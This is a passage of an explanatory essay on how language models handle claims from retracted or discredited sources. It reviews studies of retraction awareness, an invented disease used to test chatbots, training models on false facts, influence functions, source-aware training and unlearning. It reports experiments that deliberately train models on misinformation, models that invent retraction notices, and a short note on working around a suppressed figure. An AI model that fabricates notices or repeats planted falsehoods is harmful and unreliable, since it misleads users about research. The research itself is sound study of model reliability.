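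Coherence theorists can handle inferred beliefs without storing the steps of the inference. Doyle gives Gärdenfors's example of a person who believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief about rain. Whether she should keep the one about the hat depends on which of two other beliefs is more entrenched: "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining" or "if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat". If rain is his only reason for wearing the hat, the first is more entrenched and she should give up the belief about the hat too. If he wears it in any weather, the second is more entrenched and she should keep it. In the same way, the town's total should be kept if the town also weighed its rubbish.

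The ranking can go wrong, though, where a reasons-based system would not. Suppose Ruth believes the figures of 31 kilograms per household, 10,000 households and 310 tonnes in total, and decides to drop the first. She can't drop it alone, because dividing 310 tonnes by 10,000 households gives 31 kilograms again. Feldman lists a principle from Harman's book against giving up a belief that you can immediately and rationally reinstate. So she has to give up another belief as well. If she happens to be surer of the total than of the number of households, she'll give up the number of households, which may have come from a census. Doyle's system would drop the total, because the only reason for it depended on the magazine's figure of 31 kilograms.

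The same arithmetic is a problem for a developer who gets a model to stop stating the per-household figure but leaves the town's total in place. A user can ask for the total and the number of households, then divide to get the 31 kilograms.

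## How models treat claims from retracted and discredited sources

Ruth heard about the scandal but didn't connect it to her bread figure, whereas a model may never have learned of the scandal. It can revise a claim, as Ruth should have, only if its training data included the news and training linked the news to the source and the source to the claim. Researchers have mostly tested the link between the news and the source, usually with scientific papers, because journals publish dated retraction notices.

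### Whether a model knows that a journal has withdrawn an article

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Mike Thelwall asked three open models without web access about 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of attention online and in the press. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models should have learned about these retractions if they learn about any.

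Thelwall gave each model the titles and abstracts of 161 articles and asked whether the journal had withdrawn each one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 18% of the articles, Google's Gemma 3 for 16% and DeepSeek R1 for 12%. All three models recognised the same 14 articles, too many to be lucky guesses, since independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of about half an article. All three missed 125 articles.

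Even when the models recognised a retraction, they usually got the reason wrong if they gave a detailed one. Gemma, for example, correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and irreproducible results. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. Gemma's explanation would fit many retractions, much as an invented reference names a plausible journal.

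When a model answered no, it often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. It may therefore have searched the text it was given without using what it had learned in training, and a differently worded question might bring out more of that knowledge. But researchers do paste abstracts into chatbots, so the test is a fair guide to that use. Models can recognize a retraction notice in the text. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text noticed in eight of nine cases.

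Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported 28 retractions and gave about 48,800 correct answers. Given full texts, they wrongly reported 55 and gave about 49,000 correct answers, though nearly half of the full-text queries produced no usable answer. One false report included a complete notice from the wrong journal that alleged plagiarism.

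Because retractions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most of a model's flags wrong. If journals have retracted 1 article in 1,000 and a model recognises 15% of those, the average in Thelwall's test, it would correctly flag 15 of the 100 retracted articles among 100,000 and miss the other 85. With a false alarm rate of 0.06%, it would also flag about 60 sound articles, so only one flag in five would be right. Less famous retractions are probably harder to recognise, which would make these results worse.

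The models couldn't make up for this by judging the articles themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the research methods, they reported some in most of the articles, and Gemma did in nearly all. He checked a few by hand and found that some of the reported errors were trivial and others didn't exist.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), an earlier study by Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, tested whether a model would mention a retraction without being asked. GPT-4o mini rated the research quality of 217 prominent articles, 30 times each. Most of the articles were retracted, and the rest had other recorded problems, such as a correction or a formal expression of concern. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores. Some of these problems can't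 have been in the model's training data, which ended in October 2023, because the list ran to August 2024.

The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true, without mentioning the article. This is close to Ruth's situation at dinner, and the model agreed about two thirds of the time. Thelwall and colleagues had left out articles retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, because those problems don't undermine the findings. For most of the 61 claims, the retraction would be only an undercutting defeater, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake. But other work had shown at least one of the claims to be false more than a decade earlier.

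GPT-4o mini is an old, small model by 2026 standards, and the three open models are not the strongest available. But the results aren't unique to one laboratory. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* mentions another 2025 study, in the *Journal of Advanced Research*, which found that chatbots used material from retracted papers in their answers.

### Corrections that never reach the corpus

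Models can't learn about a retraction from pages that don't mention it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. For the remaining 28.4%, editors noted the retraction from the start.

Wikipedia citations of retracted papers that needed correction stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. If editors had corrected them at a constant rate, 83% would still have been uncorrected after one year and 69% after two, so a developer who copied Wikipedia during that time would have collected most of them unmarked. Citations of heavily cited papers took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge an authoritative source. Corrections came faster when a program called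 RetractionBot had flagged the reference.

Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected if an editor either removed it or added a visible warning to the article. Both help readers, but they affect a training corpus differently. A warning puts the claim and the retraction next to each other, so a model can learn to connect them. Removing the citation leaves no mention of the retraction, so if the claim remains on other websites, the model trains on those copies without any sign that the source was retracted. If an editor removes the citation but leaves the sentence, the corpus still has the claim, with even less indication of where it came from.

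Removing duplicates from a training corpus can preserve or delete a retraction notice. The Olmo 3 team's rule of keeping the most recently crawled copy favours the corrected version if a journal has added a notice to its own page. But if the crawler later found an unmarked repost on another site, the rule would keep the repost and delete the page with the notice.

### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Her team described "bixonimania", supposedly caused by using screens, in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the preprints included a statement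 that it was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the fake disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. The search-based chatbot Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*. A peer-reviewed paper also cited one of the preprints about it as evidence of an emerging condition. The journal retracted that paper after *Nature* contacted it, and the server has since taken the preprints down.

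Chatbots' answers about bixonimania, a made-up medical condition, are good evidence that they repeat what is on the web, but weak evidence about what models learn in training, because the answers came too soon. Hindustan Times dates the first posts to March 2024, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. Developers finish collecting training text months before they release a model. The GPT-4o mini version that Thelwall and colleagues tested dates from July 2024, but its training data ended in October 2023. A model with a similar gap could hardly have learned about bixonimania in training by April.

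The chatbots more likely found the posts through web search. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that she had designed the experiment around the Common Crawl archive and that chatbots also take in information from the internet in real time. Some answers may not have needed either route, because a chatbot asked about "bixonimania" can make up a plausible description from the question alone. Her other test is more convincing. She described the symptoms without naming the disease, and the chatbot suggested bixonimania after ruling out other conditions, so it must have got the word from somewhere other than her question.

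The chatbots' later answers are just as hard to interpret. About a month after *Nature* published its feature in April 2026, ChatGPT told the *Hindustan Times* columnist that it didn't recognise the term and suggested it might be a typo or a joke. Web searches may by then have led to the story of the hoax, or OpenAI may have replaced the model. Or the chatbot may not have searched this time, and the model may never have learned about the disease in training. To find out whether the withdrawal affected what models learned, a researcher would need to turn off web search and question models trained before and after the withdrawal.

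### When the prompt names the source

A chatbot that finds a page through search has an advantage over one that answers from its weights, because the software can include the page's author and publisher in the prompt. The model could then rely less on a bad source.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim changed models' answers far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief. Claims that appeared as the official result of a lookup tool were especially influential. That may be a problem if the tool returns a page from a discredited publisher.

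Some models also respond to being told how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a wrong hint. The models were told that the source of the hint was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how much the hints misled each model, in per cent.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
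|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma's answers depended strongly on how often the source was right, while Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong about as often as one that was usually right. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend than following a source that is right 90% of the time, which isn't necessarily a mistake even when the source is wrong on a particular occasion.

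Real web pages don't come with an accuracy rate, so a model has to rely on what it learned about a source in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open models with invented people, places and organisations. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers measured how the probability of an answer changed when they added sources:

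preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives table A's answer a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.75 when the prompt attributes A to a civil registry and B to a social media user. The increase of 0.20 is the model's preference for the registry. The details in the tables were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge of them.

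Overall, the models favored government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. But repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79% with further training. Without such a correction, a model could choose a discredited magazine's figure just because it appears several times in the search results, even when the results identify the source of each copy.

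These preferences are about kinds of source, but Ruth needed to know about one magazine. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores that combine several existing ratings. They asked a model for a number, told it that one of the sites had given a different number, and asked again. A change from 50 to 65 was an update of 15. A model that took reliability into account would make larger updates for more reliable sites.

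A source's reliability had little effect on how much the 13 models updated on its claims. The correlation between reliability and the size of the update was only 0.02 to 0.06. In paired comparisons, models made the larger update for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though neither mattered much. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing the source.

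Part of the reason is that the models didn't fully use the information they had about each site. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before updating, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores. The size of the updates had a correlation of 0.46 with these ratings, so the updates matched the models' own ratings only loosely. Asking for a rating also raised the correlation between updates and the real scores, but only to about 0.09.

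This doesn't contradict Schuster and colleagues, because a government registry and an anonymous social media user are much easier to tell apart than two news sites. The models in the news experiment also had their own answer to weigh against the source. Still, reports that a particular outlet has made things up are the kind of information the models used least. The experiment didn't include a full web search and tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the newest models of 2026 may do better.

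### Correcting a model after training

All these experiments put the source in the prompt. Ruth's problem arises when a model has already learned a claim in training and the source is discredited later. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu tested whether training a model on the truth is enough to fix this. They first trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then tried to correct them.

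One study tested whether models used false capitals as well as stating them. In its game, a board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of those cities. A fixed program then picks a city based on the answers. Before any correction, the eight models in the main experiment preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly, but the program picked it on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards. Many of these models therefore only partly believed the false capitals.

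Tian and Rizoiu then trained one model on the true capitals. When asked directly, it preferred the right answer at least 96% of the time, so it would have passed a simple check. In the game it was right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the false statements but received the same extra training scored 88.4%.

Only 25 of the 825 boards ended with the program picking the false capital, so the false capitals weren't responsible for most of these wrong answers. The model's yes-or-no answers had become nearly random, as if the two rounds of training had damaged its ability to use these facts. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added next to the true ones instead of replacing them, and the model then scored 82.7% after the correction. The correction experiments used a single model and three runs, so they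 show that this can happen, but not how often.

Leaving a claim out of later training didn't remove it. In one experiment, researchers took a model that gave false capitals for some countries and trained it for 2,048 more steps on text that left those countries out. The number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Other models also kept their false answers. This suggests that developers can't rely on a model to forget a claim just because later training leaves it out.

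Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on real misinformation can repeat a false claim without its specific details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the false posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

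Further training made the models repeat the false number less often, but it did not make their estimates more accurate. When the researchers asked how many people police had charged, the share of replies that gave 183 fell from 22 in 48 to 3 in 48. The true figure was 24, so the researchers also checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. Replies failed 78 of these 96 checks before the further training and 86 after it. Some of this error came from the extra training itself, because models trained on neutral text also gave numbers that were too high. For Ruth's figure, a model might stop answering "31 kilograms" but still treat household bread waste as enormous. People can also go on using a claim after a correction, although the models' errors may have a different cause.

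These experiments correct claims without discrediting their sources. A true capital or a police figure is a rebuttal, whereas news that a magazine invented its statistics is an undercutter and gives no number to replace 31. Tian and Rizoiu mention two 2025 studies, by Slocum and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that challenged models on false claims added through training, which is also different from discrediting the source that taught the claims.

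Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, although one may exist. It could be fairly simple. A researcher would train a model on 200 invented claims, with 100 attributed to magazine A and 100 to magazine B. She would then train it on reports that A had made up its figures, without repeating any of the claims. The effect of the scandal would be

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

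where each term is the average probability the model gives to that magazine's claims. If A's claims fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and B's from 0.90 to 0.85, the effect would be −0.15. The fall in B's claims measures how much the model forgets through extra training alone. Tian and Rizoiu's results are a good reason to include that comparison, and to test conclusions drawn from the claims as well as the claims themselves.

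The closest evidence is the source-tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a tag's reputation slightly affected how much the model learned from later definitions with that tag. A scandal reverses that order, because the model learns the claims before the source loses its reputation.

The wording of the training text could also affect the result. "According to the magazine, households throw away 31 kilograms" names the source before the figure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not recover the tag from the model's activity when the tag came before the name it marked. A model trained on sentences like this one might learn to give the figure after the magazine's name but not to connect the figure back to the magazine. The scandal might then make the model treat the figure as unreliable when a user mentions the magazine, but not change its answer when a user asks only how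 much bread households throw away.

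## Tracing and removing what a discredited source taught

If reports of a scandal don't change a model's answers about bread, the developer has to do so. That means finding the magazine's documents in the corpus, identifying the claims the model learned from them, removing or correcting those claims, and checking the result. Nearly all of this requires the developer to have kept the corpus.

### Finding the documents

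In a corpus like Olmo 3's, the released files keep each page's web address, so the developer can start by listing every page from the magazine's site. The list will miss reposts on other sites, and a repost may be the only copy of an article left after deduplication. The developer has to find reposts by searching for the articles' wording.

Ai2's tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) could do this. It finds the passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training text, which for one of Ai2's models came to 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the team sorted it in advance. They made an entry for every position in the corpus, consisting of the text from that position onwards, and put the entries in order like the words in a dictionary. This puts all occurrences of "households throw away 31 kilograms" next to each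 other, and a search that halves the list at each step can find them among the 4.6 trillion entries in about 43 steps.

The program searches the corpus for the answer's text, starting from each position in turn. If the corpus contains only the first ten words of that text, the search ends beside the entry with those words, and the program compares the two to find where they stop matching. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive, which are mostly long passages with rare words. An average answer of 458 tokens yields 23 passages, with up to ten documents for each. Finding the passages and fetching the documents takes about 4.5 seconds.

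Exact matching fails when someone rewords the claim. "A typical household bins 31 kg of bread" shares almost no wording with the magazine's sentence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness with computer code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but it fell far behind a rival method on snippets of more than 15 once the researchers renamed the variables, because every new name interrupts the match.

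Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the model's answer, or evidence for it. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to find copies of a known article, but it does matter for the next step, finding out what the model learned from those articles.

### Estimating what a document taught

The developer wants to know what the model would have answered without a given document. Training a new model without it would give the answer, but that takes a separate training run for every document. *Influence functions* estimate the answer from the finished model:

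I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the answer under investigation, such as "31 kilograms". ∇L is the gradient of the penalty, as in training. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of numbers describing how the average penalty curves as the weights change. Dividing I by the number of training documents estimates how much the penalty on the answer would rise if the developer removed z and retrained the model to the end. A positive score means the document supported the answer.

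Take a model with one weight that can only choose between 31 and 12. Ten documents give a figure for bread, of which eight say 31 and two say 12, so training ends with a probability of 0.8 for "31". The gradient is −0.2 for a document that says 31, and H is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The influence of one such document on the answer "31" is

(−0.2) × (−0.2) ÷ 0.16 = 0.25

Dividing that by the ten documents gives an estimated rise in the penalty of 0.025. Training on only the other nine would give a probability of 7/9 and an actual rise of 0.028, so the estimate is close.

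The estimate is much worse for a whole source. Suppose all eight documents that say 31 come from the magazine. Adding up their eight scores gives a rise of 0.2, which would leave "31" with a probability of about 0.66. But no remaining document says 31, so the probability would fall to 0. A developer who relied on this sum could conclude that the magazine mattered little, even though it was the only source of the answer.

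For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens with large models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are useful anyway. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences relevant to particular facts or points of grammar. They could then see which abilities depended on those sentences and check whether the influence scores identified the sentences.

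On average the scores favoured the relevant sentences, but they worked much better for some grammar than for facts. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." That fragment may well have made the model more likely to say "Buenos Aires", but it is no evidence that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina.

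### Documents that support a claim and documents that cause it

A document *supports* a claim if it states the claim or gives evidence for it, and *causes* the claim if the model would have been less likely to make the claim without the document. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution.

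In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, an old search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. TrackStar could search a whole corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, and it was better at finding passages that influenced the model's predictions. BM25 doesn't use the model at all, but it was better at finding passages that stated a fact.

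TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's answers. Chang and colleagues measured this by giving the finished model one more training step on each passage and recording how much the probability of the answer changed. Many of the most influential passages didn't state the fact but reinforced common names or typical answers to that kind of question. As models grew and trained on more text, the passages that influenced an answer overlapped more with those that supported it.

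To decide whether to withdraw a claim, a developer needs to know which documents support it and which sources those documents relied on. Suppose the model learned the 31-kilogram figure from a blog that copied the magazine. A perfect causal method would attribute the figure to the blog, even though the magazine is its only original source. If the model learned a figure from the magazine but a careful national survey reports the same one, the developer can keep the claim.

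Once a developer decides to remove a claim, they need to know which training text causes the model to repeat it, so they can delete that text before training again. If they delete only the documents that support the claim, other text could still make the model likely to repeat it.

So the developer can list suspect claims without influence scores by starting from the magazine's articles. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, used this approach to build a test of unlearning. They had GPT-5 extract up to five claims from each scientific paper, wrote questions about each claim, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. From 91 retracted papers they obtained 141 claims. The whole dataset, which also included unretracted papers, cost about $37 in GPT-5 fees. The developer still has to check whether any independent source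 supports each claim on the list.

### A test with 3,537 fabricated articles

Developers also need to trace answers back to their sources, for example when a user reports a suspicious answer. Methods for this are hard to test on real facts, because nobody knows for certain which documents a model learned them from. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), working at Microsoft, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They had language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and removed any whose subject seemed to be real. They call the remaining 3,537 articles FakeWiki. They trained nine open models further on these articles, then asked them questions whose answers were in only one article and its rewritten versions.

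Some of the added variants were designed to mislead methods that look only for similar text. An "anti-document" keeps an article's subject, style and much of its wording but deletes or changes the facts that answer the questions, so these methods will rank it highly although it doesn't support the answer.

The table shows how often, in per cent, a method's first ten suggestions included a correct document, averaged over the nine models. The text search column gives the best result from eleven search methods for each model and question type. The scorer is a small network that Li and colleagues trained to match answers to documents, using the text and the model's activations.

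| How the researchers put the question | Best text search | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

Even with the scorer, the right document was missing from the top ten about half the time, and usually missing when the question was indirect. That is a problem for a claim like the town's 310 tonnes, which a user might ask about without mentioning households. A real developer would also lack the known answers that Li and colleagues used to train the scorer on 80% of the articles before testing it on the rest. A real corpus has a million times as many documents, and many of its facts appear in more than one. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence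 that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

### Teaching a model to name its documents

The methods so far work on models that were not trained to know their sources. Source-aware training adds that knowledge during training. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* tested this with 100,000 short documents of invented facts about people's birthplaces, employers and so on, each with its own identifier. A model with 1.1 billion weights trained on all the documents, then learned to answer questions about half of them and cite an identifier. The test questions were about the other half.

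Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, gave poor results. An identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the entire document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. When the researchers repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The repetition added about 80% to the number of tokens, and the model also needed to see several versions of each document with the sentences reordered. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the score fell to 39.8%.

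Another version added less text to the training documents by putting the identifier only at the end, and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This also worked reasonably well, though it makes every answer longer. All of these results come from template sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", with each fact in exactly one document.

The method worked much less well on real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pages from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, scientific papers, and invented documents that the models could not have seen before, and identified each document by its title. Adding the title to the end of each passage, which they call *passive indexing*, taught a model with 7 billion weights very little about most of these sources.

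Huang and colleagues then tried *active indexing*, in which another model writes a large amount of extra training text about each document. Some of this text consists of questions about what a named document contains, which teach the model to recall facts from their source. The rest consists of questions that draw on several documents, along with cited answers, which teach the model to identify the source of a fact. The table shows citation precision, the percentage of the model's citations that were correct.

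| Source of the questions | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.0 on the Wikipedia questions and 0 on the web pages and scientific papers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Huang and colleagues restricted their own models to titles that exist in the corpus and could not do the same with GPT-4.1.

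More passes over the same labelled text didn't help a model name the document behind its own answer. In a separate test on the invented documents, extra passes lowered its score on this task from 7.8% to 6.0%, even though they raised the share of documents it could name from their full text from 27% to 75%. With active indexing, it scored 54.2% on the same task. Choosing the title most similar to the question doesn't alone explain that score, because the correct title ranked 208th out of 6,822 on average by similarity.

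These scores are still too low to rely on when deciding which claims to withdraw. About two thirds of the citations in the main tests were counted as wrong, although some of those may have named a document that supported the answer but wasn't the expected one. Wrong citations would also be hard to notice, because they always name real documents.

The extra text was seven times the size of the original corpus. At that ratio, Olmo 3's first stage would need about 42 trillion additional tokens. The paper on source-aware training suggests labelling only the sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. This could still help when a trusted source turns out to be bad, which is when people most need to revise, but it would not help with an obscure magazine that nobody thought worth labelling.

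### Training again without the documents

The most thorough way to remove what the magazine taught is to delete its articles from the corpus, along with every copy and paraphrase the developer can find, and train a new model from scratch. The new model can't learn from the deleted documents, but it can still learn the same claims from documents the search missed.

A language model can sometimes get facts right without training on any sentence that states them. Before training their comparison models, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The original Wikipedia model knew about 660 of 3,221 facts (20.5%). The version trained without those sentences missed 261 of the 660 but still got about 400 right, along with about 160 others that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think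 that removing competing answers helped. For instance, with the sentences about Warsaw gone, the model was less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The facts that survived were also ones a model might guess, such as a birthplace that fits a person's name. A model can't easily guess an arbitrary number like 31 kilograms, so Ruth's figure would probably disappear if the developer found all the copies.

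The main obstacle is the amount of computing that retraining takes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics chips. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's first stage used about a thousand times as many. Few developers would repeat a run of that size because of one magazine. Leaving the magazine out adds almost no work when they are training a new model anyway, so deletion may have to wait until then, and users of the current model keep getting the old figure in the meantime.

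### Unlearning

*Unlearning* changes the existing model instead. The developer collects questions and answers that the model should forget, the *forget set*, and others that it should still answer correctly, the *retain set*. Further training then looks for new weights θ′ that make this sum as small as possible:

(average of log p(a | q) over the forget set) + λ × (average of −log p(a | q) over the retain set)

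Here p(a | q) is the probability that the model with the new weights gives answer a to question q. The second average is the ordinary training penalty. The first has the opposite sign, so training on it makes the unwanted answers less likely. The number λ sets how much the retained answers count.

Suppose the model gives "31 kilograms" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, and a change to the weights would lower these to 0.01 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the sum falls from −0.05 to −3.9, so training would make the change even though it damages the answer about Australia. With λ = 10, the sum rises from 0.4 to 2.3, so training would avoid the change.

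The first term has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Training can therefore keep damaging the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Negative preference optimisation* replaces that term with (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a setting. This shrinks to zero as p does, so its effect on the weights fades once the answer has become unlikely.

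Paul and colleagues tested both kinds of method on claims from the retracted papers, using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They divided the questions about each claim into two differently worded sets, A and B. If unlearning on one set removes the claim, the model should also fail the questions in the other. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. "Gradient difference" is the sum above, and the preference method also includes a retain set.

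| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | Claims from papers cited by the retracted ones | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference on A | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo, gradient difference on B | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama, preference method on A | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

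None of the three rows shows the claims removed with everything else intact. In the first, the model stopped answering the questions it had trained on but answered most of the others as before, so testing only set A would have suggested that the claims were gone. The other two rows show more forgetting across both sets, but also worse answers about the cited papers, which nobody had retracted. Llama also lost nearly 14 points on the general knowledge test.

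Scores of 44 or 45 may represent more forgetting than they seem to. All the questions were multiple choice, true or false, a choice of words for a blank, or a judgement about whether a reason explains an assertion. If the four types were equally common, a guesser would get roughly 35 to 40% right. OLMo was therefore close to guessing on the questions it had trained on, which is about what one would expect of a model that had never learned the claims. Llama's 12.8% is far below that. A model can score that low only if it avoids the right answers or has stopped giving usable ones, and neither is the same as never having learned the claims.

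A model shouldn't respond to most retractions by avoiding the right answer. In examples from the computer science papers, Paul and colleagues show several methods changing a correct "true" to "false". But when a retraction removes the support for a claim without showing that it's false, a model that switches from asserting the claim to denying it has replaced one unsupported belief with another. It should say that it doesn't know, or that the paper making the claim was retracted, but the sum above rewards neither answer.

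A developer checking the result has to look beyond the correct answers. Paul and colleagues also measured how much the penalty on each answer rose after unlearning. After gradient difference on set A, OLMo's penalty rose by 3.53 on the set A questions and by only 0.15 on the set B questions. This means the probability of the answers fell by a factor of about 34 on set A and 1.2 on set B. The study covers only 91 retracted papers and two fairly small models, and it doesn't test methods that try to find and change a claim's internal representation, so better methods may exist.

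### Correcting one figure

If a proper survey finds that households throw away 12 kilograms, the developer may prefer a model that answers 12 kilograms to one that gives no answer. *Editing* changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. The belief has changed only if the model's answers to questions that depend on it change too. For example, a model that answers 12 kilograms should also give 120 tonnes as the total for a town of 10,000 households.

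Whether editing the figure for each household also changes the model's answer for the town's total may depend on how the model gets that total. If it multiplies, the new household figure could carry over. If it learned "310 tonnes" directly from the town's waste plan, the developer has to find and edit that total too.

Even the first case isn't certain to work. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected model could name the true capitals but usually failed in the game that required it to use them. Editing methods other than ordinary further training might do better. The developer therefore also has to ask the model for totals, comparisons and other conclusions that depend on the figure, and check that unrelated answers haven't changed.

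Unlike a survey, the scandal supplies no new figure, so the developer would have to teach the model to say that it knows of no reliable figure. The model would need to give the same answer about the town's total.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

It is much easier to remove a fact from a database than from a model. A searchable store that supplies passages for the prompt can record where each passage came from, and also where its author got the information:

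| Passage in the store | Publisher | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Households throw away 31 kilograms of bread a year | The magazine | Its own article |
| The average home wastes about 31 kg of bread | A blog | The magazine |
| Households throw away 12 kilograms of bread a year | A survey institute | Its own measurements |

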